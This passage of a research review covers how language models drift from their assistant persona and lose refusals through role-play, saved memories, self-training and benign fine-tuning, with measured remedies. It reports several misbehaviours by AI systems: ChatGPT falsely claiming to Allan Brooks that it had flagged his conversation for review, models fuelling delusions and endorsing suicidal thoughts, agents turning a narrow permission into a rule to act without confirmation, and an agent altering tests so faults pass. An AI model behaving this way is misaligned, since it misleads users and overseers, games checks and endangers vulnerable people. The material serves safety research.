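Lu and colleagues tested models with 1,100 prompts that assigned them a persona likely to go along with harmful requests. The models gave harmful replies 65–89% of the time, compared with 0.5–4.5% for harmful questions without a persona. Steering the models towards the assistant end of the axis significantly reduced the harmful replies. Outright refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models, because the models usually gave a harmless answer instead.

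The axis seems to exist before post-training creates the assistant. When the researchers added it to base models, the models more often described themselves in terms that suit therapists or consultants. Post-training apparently built the assistant largely from helpful human characters that the models had already learned in pretraining.

### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues next had three other models play users who were not trying to make the model misbehave. The conversations ran up to 15 turns and covered four kinds of subject, with 100 conversations per subject for each pairing of models. The model stayed close to its usual character when the user wanted help with coding or writing. It drifted much further when the user discussed emotional problems, as in therapy, or questioned it about AI and its own awareness.

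The drift seems to depend more on the user's latest message than on a gradual buildup over the conversation. The content of that message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. If every message pushed the model a little further, we'd expect the latest message to predict the movement better than the position.

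Whether the model stayed in character depended mostly on the kind of message it had just received. Practical requests kept it in character or brought it back, while emotional disclosures and demands to reflect on its own nature moved it out of character. Conversation length could still matter indirectly, because people may disclose more as a conversation goes on, and the model's replies may encourage them to.

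In a separate two-turn test, the researchers asked a model to play a role, then asked it a harmful question. Replies were more often harmful when the first turn had moved the model further from the assistant end. The correlations were 0.39–0.52, so position explains only about 15–27% of the variation. The role also mattered. "Angel" and "demon" were similarly far from the assistant end, but the model gave more harmful replies as the demon.

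Drift is also reversible within a conversation. In one example, Qwen took on an unethical persona and consistently gave the information requested. After the user asked several ordinary practical questions, its activations returned to the assistant range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs, so the persona had suppressed its refusals without erasing them.

### Limiting the drift

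Lu and colleagues then tried to prevent drift by setting a minimum for the assistant component of the model's activations, which they call activation capping. At each chosen layer, they replaced the activation h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection onto the axis, v is scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum. If τ is 5 and the projection is 2, the formula adds three units of v and raises it to 5. If the projection is already 7, nothing changes. The method therefore acts only when the model has moved too far from the assistant, unlike ordinary steering, which pushes all the time.

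They set τ at the 25th percentile of projections in a large collection of assistant and role-playing replies, which was close to the average for the ordinary assistant. They capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This reduced harmful replies to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

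That result is useful but not a complete fix, because a 60% reduction from starting rates of 65–89% would still leave about 26–35% of the prompts producing harmful replies. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and minimum that did best on these same tests, so the method might do somewhat worse on new prompts.

There is less evidence for ordinary drift, only a few example conversations that the researchers replayed with capping switched on. In one, Qwen had encouraged a simulated user's belief that the model was awakening, even after the user mentioned that relatives were worried. With capping, it gave more measured replies. In another, Llama had eventually endorsed a distressed user's suicidal thoughts, while the capped version recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. These examples show that capping can prevent such replies, but not how often it would.

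All the users were simulated, and simulated users may disclose distress faster or more explicitly than real ones would. None of the three models was a leading commercial model, and none was trained to reason before answering.

### The Brooks transcripts

Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, had a much longer real conversation with ChatGPT. Over three weeks in May 2025, it convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the conversation ran to more than a million words over 300 hours. Brooks later sued OpenAI, and the court order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists his case alongside the Raines'.

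Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. Adler ran on them some of the classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released for studying emotional well-being in ChatGPT conversations. In a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming the user's uniqueness, according to Zeff (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*.

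So tools that OpenAI had helped to build could detect the problem, even though the model continued as before. But Adler applied them afterwards, and it is unclear whether OpenAI was running them on live conversations at the time. Adler told Nolan that the signal "was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". A classifier can protect people only if its flags lead to action, such as a blocked reply or a human review.

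When Brooks finally realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT claimed to have flagged the conversation for human review. As OpenAI confirmed to Adler, ChatGPT can't trigger such a review or see whether automatic systems have flagged anything. When Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team himself, the first replies were generic and included advice on how to change the name ChatGPT called him.

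Acting on every flag would be difficult too. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 665 people correctly and nearly 10,000 incorrectly, so about 6% of its flags would be right. Repeated flags in one conversation are stronger evidence than a single flag, and Brooks's chats had many.

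### From single cases to causes

The Brooks transcripts don't show that ChatGPT forgot its safety training. We can't tell from a single sample of 200 messages whether the model agreed more at the end than at the beginning, and agreeing too much isn't the same as no longer refusing requests it was trained to refuse. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, attributed much of the problem to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. If that tendency was there from the first message, training had produced it, and the long conversation only gave it more time to cause harm.

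Brooks broke out of the delusion with help from Google's Gemini. Gemini was a different model as well as a fresh conversation, so its better judgment doesn't show that the long context was to blame. Such cases also don't always go from safe to unsafe. In another that Nolan describes, ChatGPT's initial replies appeared to encourage a man's delusions and anger before its safety filters activated and it urged him to seek help.

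Researchers also hear about these conversations because they went badly, which makes the model look worse than it usually is. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) measured this by replaying 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had reported psychological harm. Each model received the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, yet it showed substantially less harmful behaviour in the replay than in the transcripts. Moore and colleagues expected this because they had deliberately selected harmful conversations, and when a model's replies vary by chance, a second try at the worst ones will usually be better.

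Replays can also test the effect of context, since the user can't adapt to the model being tested. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave more delusional replies and made fewer attempts to discourage violence when the history was longer. The effect remained after Moore and colleagues accounted for the amount of assistant text in the history, so the model's tendency to continue earlier replies probably isn't the whole explanation. This is better evidence than any single case that the context of a real conversation can make a model less safe when nobody is attacking it. However, the data come from only 18 people, and the excerpts contain at most 20 messages, far fewer than the Brooks conversation.

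Moore and colleagues also tested the models without a chat app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that people mostly use chat apps, which researchers almost never test. An app may add hidden instructions and notes from earlier chats, and Moore and colleagues suggest that these additions may explain some of the difference between GPT-4o's original replies and its replies in the replay.

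## Memory that carries the effect into later conversations

If someone used repeated prompting to get past a model's refusals last week and the app saved notes on the conversation, a new chat today may have part of that conversation in its context.

A system with a store of notes M selects the part that seems relevant to the prompt x, written M(x). This changes the probability of a reply y from p(y | x; θ) to p(y | x, M(x); θ). The weights θ stay the same, so stored memory works through in-context learning, but its effect continues after the conversation is closed.

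### One cycle of writing and reading

The model usually writes the notes itself, using a tool that creates and edits files. A chat assistant might note a user's preferences, while an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) might save records of completed tasks or lessons from them. When a new conversation starts, the software either puts the whole file into the context or searches it for the most relevant entries. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes agents that save their successful runs and later retrieve the ones closest in meaning to the new task.

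Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, give a harmless example. In the first chat, a user insists that throwing belongings away is never right and asks for a keep-everything method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent writes in its user-profile file that the user prefers this method. The researchers wipe the conversation but keep the file. In a new chat, the user asks for the introduction to a decluttering guide for clients, without mentioning the method. With the profile in its context, the agent writes an introduction that tells clients to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving.

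Mao and colleagues call this persistent sycophancy, and they tested sixteen models in two agent frameworks on a benchmark of 1,600 such two-chat tasks. Later answers sided with the claim or relied on it 68.1% of the time when the agent had saved it, compared with 35.6% when it stayed in the first chat. The lower rate is not zero because the questions alone can lead a model to the same view.

The agents chose what to save, so part of this gap may come from claims they would have gone along with anyway. Comparing runs of the same task narrows the gap only slightly, to 28.4 percentage points. The agents also changed the claims when they wrote them down. In 38.8% of runs, the note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, for example by turning an opinion into a settled fact about the user. In 25.0%, the note left out that the claim came from the user.

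Newer models do better here, but memory still affects them. In one framework, the failure rate was 70.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. Across the four newest models from families with several generations, failures were 2.4 times as common when the agent had saved the claim. *PersistBench* (2026) gave 18 models prewritten memories and found a median failure rate above 90% for sycophancy caused by memory. Neither benchmark tested whether models refuse harmful requests, but both show that a note can change a model's answers when nobody in the conversation is applying pressure.

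### A coding agent that refused less

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured refusals directly in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They gave a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B three rounds of ordinary software-repair problems, after which it summarised strategies from its own attempts. They then asked it for malicious code, with and without those strategies in its context.

With memory, the refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the attack success rate per request rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Refusals fell more than successful attacks rose because a quarter of the replies with memory neither refused nor counted as successful attacks.

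To counter this, the researchers told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently. Refusals rose to 66.9% and attack success fell to 13.1%. The reminder restored about 28% of the lost refusals, even though the model still had the same weights that had produced a 99.4% refusal rate.

Shao and colleagues also tested how an agent's behavior changes when it has memories of how earlier customers rated its actions. In 40 constructed cases, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often repeated whatever had earned good ratings, even when it harmed the user or the business. They never did so without the memories. The same kind of reminder reduced the average rate of unsafe actions from 71.8% to 51.4%.

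In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved stably until, between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then suddenly started giving refunds too readily. This result suggests that one episode can matter a great deal, but it comes from a single simulation with ten test questions at each check, so it doesn't show that memory usually works this way.

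### Experience from harmless tasks

The coding result leaves open whether the strategies weakened the refusals or whether any extra text would have done the same. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several from the Qwen3 family. Their agents collected experience only from harmless web or household tasks, then faced harmful ones.

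Attack success rose for every model on all three safety tests, by 6–14 percentage points on harmful browser tasks, 3–12 on household hazards, and 2–7 on a broader set of web tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safest model on the browser test, still rose from 17% to 23%.

For five of the models, Zhao and colleagues then replaced the retrieved experience with equally long but uninformative instructions. On the browser test, GPT-4o's attack success rate was 37% without experience, 51% with it, and 38% with the filler. The corresponding rates for DeepSeek-V3.2 were 48%, 64%, and 49%. The content of the experience mattered much more than its length, at least for the few entries the agents retrieved at a time.

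When agents kept adding experience as they worked, attack success rose early and never returned to its starting level. In the longest run, of more than 800 steps, it rose slightly for Qwen3-32B, from about 52% to just over 55%. The lack of recovery is not surprising, because the agent kept storing records of harmless tasks and nothing in its memory would prompt it to start refusing again.

Zhao and colleagues also let agents store experience from 50 harmful tasks. Attack success rose further when the stored records showed the agents carrying out those tasks. Storing records of refusals largely prevented this rise, even when they were mixed with records of compliance, but it also made the agents refuse too much, so they completed fewer harmless tasks. This matches the Bayesian account of in-context learning, in which refusals in the context are evidence that more refusals will follow.

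### Amount, content and order

A memory that grows for months could become riskier because it contains more text, more of the wrong text, or because of the order in which events entered it. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in office assistants. They mainly measured whether an assistant did things such as leaking private information or making unauthorised commitments, so their measure covers safety more broadly than refusals.

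The researchers first showed that counting violations over time doesn't isolate the effect of memory. An assistant handling emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, committed more violations as the months passed, but so did one without memory, because the emails themselves became more sensitive. The researchers therefore froze the memory after every 200 interactions and asked the same 40 questions each time. They counted a violation only if the assistant responded safely without memory and the unsafe content came from a stored item.

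When the questions were kept the same, violations generally rose as memory grew. In simulated medical and university offices, systems that searched their whole history reached rates of about 30–50%, while one that favoured recent items mostly stayed at 10–20%. All of them had processed the same history, so the amount of past interaction can't fully explain the violations. What the system retrieves matters more. Al-Tawaha and colleagues give the example of an assistant that looks up one diabetic patient's notes and includes them in its reply to another.

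Shuffling the history didn't remove the upward trend in most systems, though it substantially reduced violations in one that organises memories as a tree. Al-Tawaha and colleagues conclude that accumulated content is the main cause and order is secondary. The shuffling result supports their claim about order, but it can't separate the effect of content from the effect of amount, because both increase as the history grows.

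A separate test on agents with access to a user's files varied only the amount of unrelated text. Each agent's memory held one of its own notes describing an unsafe workflow, plus up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated developer conversations. Violations increased with the amount of unrelated text in all seven combinations of model and platform. The test had only 20 tasks, so a rate of 10% means two failures. The result doesn't contradict the filler experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who added far less text.

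The rates for office assistants are probably too high. Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose questions that had caused trouble in a pilot, and a human check of 855 pairs of replies confirmed only 81 of the 161 violations that their automated method had attributed to memory. They argue that these errors can't create a trend because they raise all the rates equally. But the automated judge wrongly flagged 16.5% of safe replies written with memory and only 4.5% of those written without it. If its mistakes also become more common as more irrelevant material enters the context, they could account for part of the trend.

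### Do completed tasks teach a habit of acting?

Zhao and colleagues attribute their results to the content of the experience. Records of completed tasks describe how to proceed but almost never when to stop, so an agent that reads several of them becomes more inclined to act. In one household test, an agent had to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. It retrieved general advice about locating objects and dividing tasks into steps, then planned the task without objecting.

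Some of their evidence supports this explanation well. Retrieving more records made agents less safe, even though each record was harmless. We would expect this if every completed task adds a little evidence that the assistant completes tasks in this setting. Adding records of refusals made agents safer.

Their hand-labelled cases are weaker support. Annotators examined cases where experience turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and attributed most of them to records of actions. But they could choose from only three causes, and two of those were kinds of action record. The third was that experience had only fixed the format of the agent's output, which let it finish a task it had previously failed. This accounted for 18–39% of the household cases, depending on the model. In those cases the agent had apparently become more competent rather than lost a refusal.

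A habit of acting also can't explain why memories without tasks weaken refusals. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave five models harmless memories of users' hobbies, work and plans. Averaged over eight kinds of harmful request, the attack success rate against GPT-4o rose from 14.5% to between 24.5% and 29.3%, depending on the memory system. The rate against DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 9.0% to between 21.4% and 30.9%.

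Guo and colleagues suggest that personal details make a harmful request look legitimate. When they added conversations about one theme, such as money trouble or illness, attack success rose mainly for requests related to that theme. In Qwen3-8B, memories also moved the activations for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones. This would weaken refusal earlier than a habit of acting would, by making the model less likely to treat the request as harmful.

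The way an agent words its notes may matter more than the tasks it has completed. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), users told agents during minor coding chores that they didn't need to keep asking for confirmation. The agents later faced simulated high-stakes tasks that required checking before acting. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without checking in less than 1% of cases. With their own notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66–81% of cases and Opus 4.7 in 35–58%.

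The notes usually had more effect than the original transcripts, although both described the same completed chores. In the notes, the agents had turned permission for one chore into a general rule. Sonnet 4.6, for example, wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". A judge model rated 93% of the notes as broader than the user's instruction.

The difference was even clearer in another experiment, where agents spent ten sessions correctly updating outdated software tests. They then encountered broken code with a correct test, and should have reported the problem without changing the test. Claude Sonnet 5 altered the test so that it no longer detected the fault in 82.3% of cases with its notes, compared with 0.8% with transcripts and 3.2% without memory. For this model, a record of completed work was harmful only after the model turned it into a rule.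 For Sonnet 4.6, however, transcripts alone raised the rate from 11.0% to 44.7%.

The habit of acting therefore plausibly explains part of the effect, mainly for agents that store lessons from their work. It doesn't explain the effect of personal memories, and a rule that has lost its original limits may do more damage than any number of completed tasks. Liang and colleagues measured checking and honesty rather than refusals, so someone would still need to repeat their comparison of notes and transcripts using harmful requests.

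### What deletion and filtering restore

Since the weights haven't changed, deleting the whole memory should restore the model's original refusal rate, apart from chance variation. Consistent with this, the same models were generally safer without memory than with it, though some still complied with many harmful requests even then. *MemEvoBench* (2026) also reports that attack success dropped substantially when the researchers removed a memory that had already become harmful. By the definitions used for forgetting, the memory had suppressed the refusals rather than erased them.

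Less drastic remedies had mixed results. The table gives the share of unsafe or failed responses in four experiments. The experiments used different tests, so their figures can't be compared.

| Remedy | No memory, or claim not saved | With memory | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace experience with filler (Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o, browser test) | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Tell the agent that memories are only references (Shao and colleagues) | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
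| Warn against using personal details to justify a request (Guo and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, one memory system) | 23.1% | 28.7% | 19.6% |
| Ask the agent twice to correct its notes (Mao and colleagues, MiniMax-M3, one framework) | 30.0% | 35.3% | 29.9% |

Guo and colleagues tested a warning that brought the attack success rate below its level without memory. The warning probably made the model more careful in general, so this result doesn't prove that personal details caused the whole problem. With another memory system, the same warning left attack success slightly above the no-memory level and made the assistant noticeably worse at using its memories.

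An agent may not delete a claim from its notes when asked. In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, about three-quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes after two requests to correct or delete them. The agent's later answers improved anyway, perhaps because it had written a correction beside the claim. Taking the claim back in conversation without mentioning the notes helped less.

Strongly instructing the agent not to save the claim worked about as well as correcting the note. Failures fell from 35.3% to 29.3%, although the agent still saved the claim in 14.2% of runs, down from 22.8%. If the failure rates for saved and unsaved claims had not changed, the drop in saved notes would account for only about two of those six percentage points. The instruction must also have made the remaining notes less harmful or the agent more cautious.

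Filtering is meant to keep useful memories and block dangerous ones. Liang and colleagues point out that the notes in these studies contain no malicious content, so a filter that looks for it won't catch them. Checking the notes for overly broad rules is also unreliable, because the researchers' ratings of how broad a note was didn't consistently predict unsafe actions.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues instead check the retrieved notes against the new request before the model replies. Their monitor looks for signs such as a note about someone other than the person in the request. It caught 97% of memory-caused violations in the medical office and 98% in the university office. Judging by the published scores, only about 54% and 40% of its warnings were correct, so a system that dropped every flagged note would lose many harmless ones. The researchers did not measure how safe or useful an assistant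 would be after filtering.

Deleting all memory also removes records of refusals and warnings, which can keep a model cautious in later chats. OpenAI's safety summaries serve this purpose. Deletion can't reverse self-training, in which an agent uses its experience to change its own weights.

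## How further training wears refusals away

A conversation doesn't change a model's weights unless someone uses it for training. Developers can do this by rewarding the model for replies that users liked, or by using the conversations as training examples. They can also let a model train on tasks it sets itself, so that no person chooses the training material.

### From conversations to weights

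Developers who use reinforcement learning usually combine several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe. For an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company's early assessment was that the ratings and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

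As an invented example of how this could happen, suppose an honest reply scores 0.7 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.9. Training on the main reward alone would favour the honest reply, but once user ratings make up more than about 43% of the total score, training favours the flattering one.

OpenAI described a problem with flattery and did not report that the model answered harmful requests more often. But users probably dislike refusals, so a reward based on their ratings could weaken refusals in the same way.

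OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its automated evaluations and a small user trial looked good, and none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users couldn't have solved the problem by opening a new chat. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, then spent about a day restoring the previous version of the model.

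When developers train a model directly on conversations, the effect on its refusals depends heavily on whether they reuse the users' prompts or the model's replies. Ouyang and colleagues reused customers' prompts but had contractors write the example answers, so the model was not trained to imitate concessions that customers had extracted. If a developer instead fine-tuned a model on its own unscreened replies, the model would be trained to imitate each concession, and a refusal that had weakened in only one conversation would become slightly weaker in all of them. It is unclear whether any commercial model has lost refusals this way.

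### Models that train on their own tasks

The evidence is much better for self-training, in which a model generates problems, tries to solve them and learns from its successes. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) tested two such methods on Qwen3-4B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In one, the model practises mathematical reasoning on problems it has generated. In the other, it both sets and solves the problems, using no outside data. Neither method rewards the model for answering harmful requests or for refusing them.

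Before self-training, the three models refused 96–99% of 520 harmful requests. After 500 training steps, they refused about 70–75%, with most of the drop in the first 200 steps. In a 5,000-step run, Gemma-2-2B's refusal rate kept falling, though more slowly, and reached 61%.

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy that restricts changes to the parts of the model most responsible for refusing. They use a separate tool to break the model's activity into many small features, then select the 1.2–1.8% that contribute most to a refusal. During self-training, they subtract a penalty from the usual objective:

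objective = task reward − λ · Σᵢ D(original activity of feature i ‖ current activity of feature i)

The sum runs over the selected features, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The other features can change freely. With this penalty, refusal rates stayed above 95% and the models improved at their tasks about as much as they did without it. In the 5,000-step run, Gemma refused 95.8% of harmful requests and scored 45.4 on capability tests, compared with 45.8 without the penalty. Directly rewarding safe outputs protected refusals less well and slowed the models' progress.

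The result is promising, but some details need checking. The study gives λ as 0.1 in one passage and 0.8 in another. When Liu and colleagues varied λ, a value of 0.5 gave a refusal rate of only about 90% for Llama, which is hard to reconcile with 0.1 being enough for 95%. They also report the same final refusal rate, 69.85%, for two different models without the penalty. They say only that the models refused fewer than 18% of ordinary requests, and a rate near 18% would still be a serious drawback.

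Preserving the selected features evidently helps a lot, but other parts of the model also contribute to refusals. When the researchers switched those features off completely, Llama still refused 48.7% of harmful requests.

### When harmless data is enough

Most people who change a model's weights use ordinary fine-tuning, for example to teach it a company's style or a specialist subject. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and co-authors reported that this could compromise a model's safety even when nobody intended it to. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) notes that one dataset Qi's team found could do this was Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers.

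Experiments on newer models confirm the finding. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly, another general instruction dataset. The model's safety score, which a separate reward model assigned, fell from about 5 to below 1. Asif and Amiri found that training on school mathematics made Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B substantially less safe, though training on harmful examples had a larger effect. Microsoft researchers reported in February 2026 that further training could undo the safety alignment of 15 language models.

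Only some harmless datasets weakened refusals in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), which covers 138 fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion weights. A good explanation therefore has to account for why some harmless datasets weaken refusals and others don't.

Some of the measured loss may also be a change in wording. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that software that searches for stock refusal phrases undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning changes their style. A model that used to write "I'm sorry, but I can't help" might now write "No, that's dangerous". Studies that use a judge model avoid most of this problem.

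### Conflicting gradients and sensitive weights

Gradients can show when training on a harmless task will weaken refusals that share its weights. Let L_new be the model's error on the new task and L_refuse its error on a set of refusal examples. The gradient ∇L shows how each error changes as the weights change. A training step of size η moves the weights by −η∇L_new, which changes the refusal error by approximately

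ΔL_refuse ≈ −η (∇L_refuse · ∇L_new)

If the two gradients point in partly opposite directions, their dot product is negative and the refusal error rises. In a model with only two weights, for example, the refusal gradient could be (−0.5, 1) and the new task's gradient (1, 0). Their dot product is −0.5, so a step of size 0.1 raises the refusal error by 0.05. If the gradients were perpendicular, a small step would leave refusals almost unchanged.

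Such conflicts could be more likely when the new data resembles the original safety data, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier research that links this similarity to the loss of safety. For example, training a model on direct answers to harmless questions about shooting photographs or killing a computer process might make it less likely to refuse harmful requests that use the same words. Training on unrelated material might do less damage, which would help explain why some harmless datasets weaken refusals and others don't.

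Another explanation is that refusals depend on a small set of weights, or on the weights staying within a limited region that some researchers call a safe basin. Small changes within that region would weaken refusals only slightly, but refusals would fail quickly once training moved the weights outside it.

Wang and colleagues tested this by tracking the weights throughout fine-tuning. They made one copy of the original model less safe by training it on harmful examples, and another safer by training it on preferences for safe replies. Subtracting the original weights from each copy's weights gave a "danger" direction and a "safety" direction. They then measured how far ordinary fine-tuning had moved the weights along each:

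p(t) = (θₜ − θ₀) · v

where θ₀ is the original set of weights, θₜ is the set after t steps, and v is the direction scaled to length 1.

In Qwen3-8B, harmless fine-tuning moved the weights consistently in the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. The weights moved quickly at first, but the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1 as the movement slowed. This is roughly what we would expect if the model had left a safe basin.

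However, the danger direction may represent more than danger. Wang and colleagues found it by supervised fine-tuning on harmful questions and answers, and the harmless run used the same method on harmless ones. Both runs could have taught the model to answer any question directly. That would weaken refusals even if nothing in the harmless examples resembled harmful content.

### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a more general explanation, based on how little data refusal training uses compared with pretraining. It treats a language model as a compression program that encodes text in fewer bits when it predicts the text better. A token the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10.

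A program with limited capacity that has to compress several datasets does best overall by giving priority to the largest. Suppose the pretraining data is k times as large as the alignment data, and a small new dataset joins them. Under their assumptions, Ji and colleagues prove that

rate of damage to alignment data ≈ k × rate of damage to pretraining data

up to a constant factor. If k were 10,000, the new data would worsen the model's fit to its alignment data roughly 10,000 times as fast as its fit to its pretraining data. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring much further. They call the tendency to return to pretrained behaviour elasticity.

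The theory predicts that a model is easier to train back towards its earlier behaviour than forwards. To test this, Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of each model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on the outputs of later ones and vice versa. Training backwards gave a lower error in all 27 comparisons across three Llama models and three datasets. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different text, so the earlier versions' outputs may simply have been easier to predict.

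Elasticity also predicts that a more thoroughly aligned model will revert faster. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safety training began safer but declined faster and ended up less safe. A model that starts safer can be expected to decline faster, but that wouldn't explain why it ends up less safe. The initial drop was also faster in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

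These experiments used data that directly opposed the earlier training, so they don't show that elasticity explains why training on harmless data weakens refusals. The theorem also assumes that a model compresses all its data together, whereas in fine-tuning a model normally sees only the new data. Ji and colleagues say the theory's main limitation is a different assumption, about how the data is distributed.

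Dataset size alone can't explain why some harmless datasets weaken refusals and others of similar size do not. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) tries to explain the difference by extending elasticity to single examples. It proposes that a model reverts most when the new answers differ greatly from what it would have predicted, which brings elasticity closer to the gradient-based explanation.

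The order of the training data also matters. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained copies of a model with 1 billion weights on different text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, then gave them identical instruction and refusal training. The copies then refused about equally often. Further training on preferences for helpful answers lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the copy that had last seen ordinary web text, and by 24.0 points in the copy that had last seen safety-related text. The protection depended on the safety text coming last, not only on how much of it there was.

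### Narrow refusals revert faster

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain reversion by the variety of a model's replies instead of the size of its datasets. In the simplest version of their theory, which covers one token and ignores interactions between tokens, the pull on the model's safety is

rebound = −s Σ aᵢ² + (1 − s) Σ bⱼ²

where s is the probability of a safe reply. The aᵢ are the probabilities of the possible next tokens given that the reply will be safe, and the bⱼ are the same for unsafe replies. A negative result pulls the model towards unsafe replies.

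The sums of squares measure how little the opening words vary within each kind of reply. If every refusal opens with the same word, Σaᵢ² is 1. If refusals have ten equally common openings, it is 0.1. For a model that replies safely 95% of the time and whose unsafe replies have 20 equally common openings, the pull would be −0.95 if all refusals opened with the same word and −0.09, about a tenth as strong, if they had ten equally common openings.

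Huang and colleagues trained models on four sets of safety data, ranging from one fixed refusal template to refusals in many styles. Among models that started equally safe, those trained on narrower refusals became unsafe faster during later training, even when that training used the harmless Alpaca data. Differences in initial safety therefore don't explain the result.

Further training can also remove misaligned behaviour. When Huang and colleagues trained models on misaligned replies and then on ordinary ones, a few steps of the second training removed most of it. This also fits elasticity, because both aligned and misaligned models move back towards their original behaviour.

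But the models did not return all the way. Gemma-2-2B's average log-probability per token on the safety data was −1.38 before any safety training. After 1,024 steps of safety training and enough reverse training to bring its behaviour back to the starting level, it was −1.04. The model still predicted the safety data better than it had at the start, which a pull towards pretraining can't explain by itself. This remaining effect also matters for whether lost refusals can return.

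Huang and colleagues could not measure the forces directly in a full-sized model, so their experiments show only that the general pattern fits the theory. The theory also covers only supervised fine-tuning with limited data. But it gives a practical reason to avoid stock refusals, which an explanation based only on dataset size would not.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The training method may matter as much as the training data. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught Qwen 2.5 3B mathematics, science questions and tool use through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with dozens of settings for each method. Both methods improved the new skill by about the same amount, but supervised fine-tuning weakened the model's general abilities, while reinforcement learning left them nearly unchanged.

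The difference seems to come from whose answers the model learns from. The answers used in supervised fine-tuning may be very unlike its own, whereas reinforcement learning builds on answers it already gives, so the model tends to stay close to its existing behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the amount of forgetting followed the average divergence between the old and new models on the new task:

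forgetting depends on E[D(π₀ ‖ π)]

where π₀ is the original model, π is the trained one, and E is the average over prompts from the new task. This quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in the language models.

In the small network, the researchers could work out which correct answers would change the model least. Supervised fine-tuning on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is strong evidence, at least in that simple case, that the choice of answers matters more than the training method.

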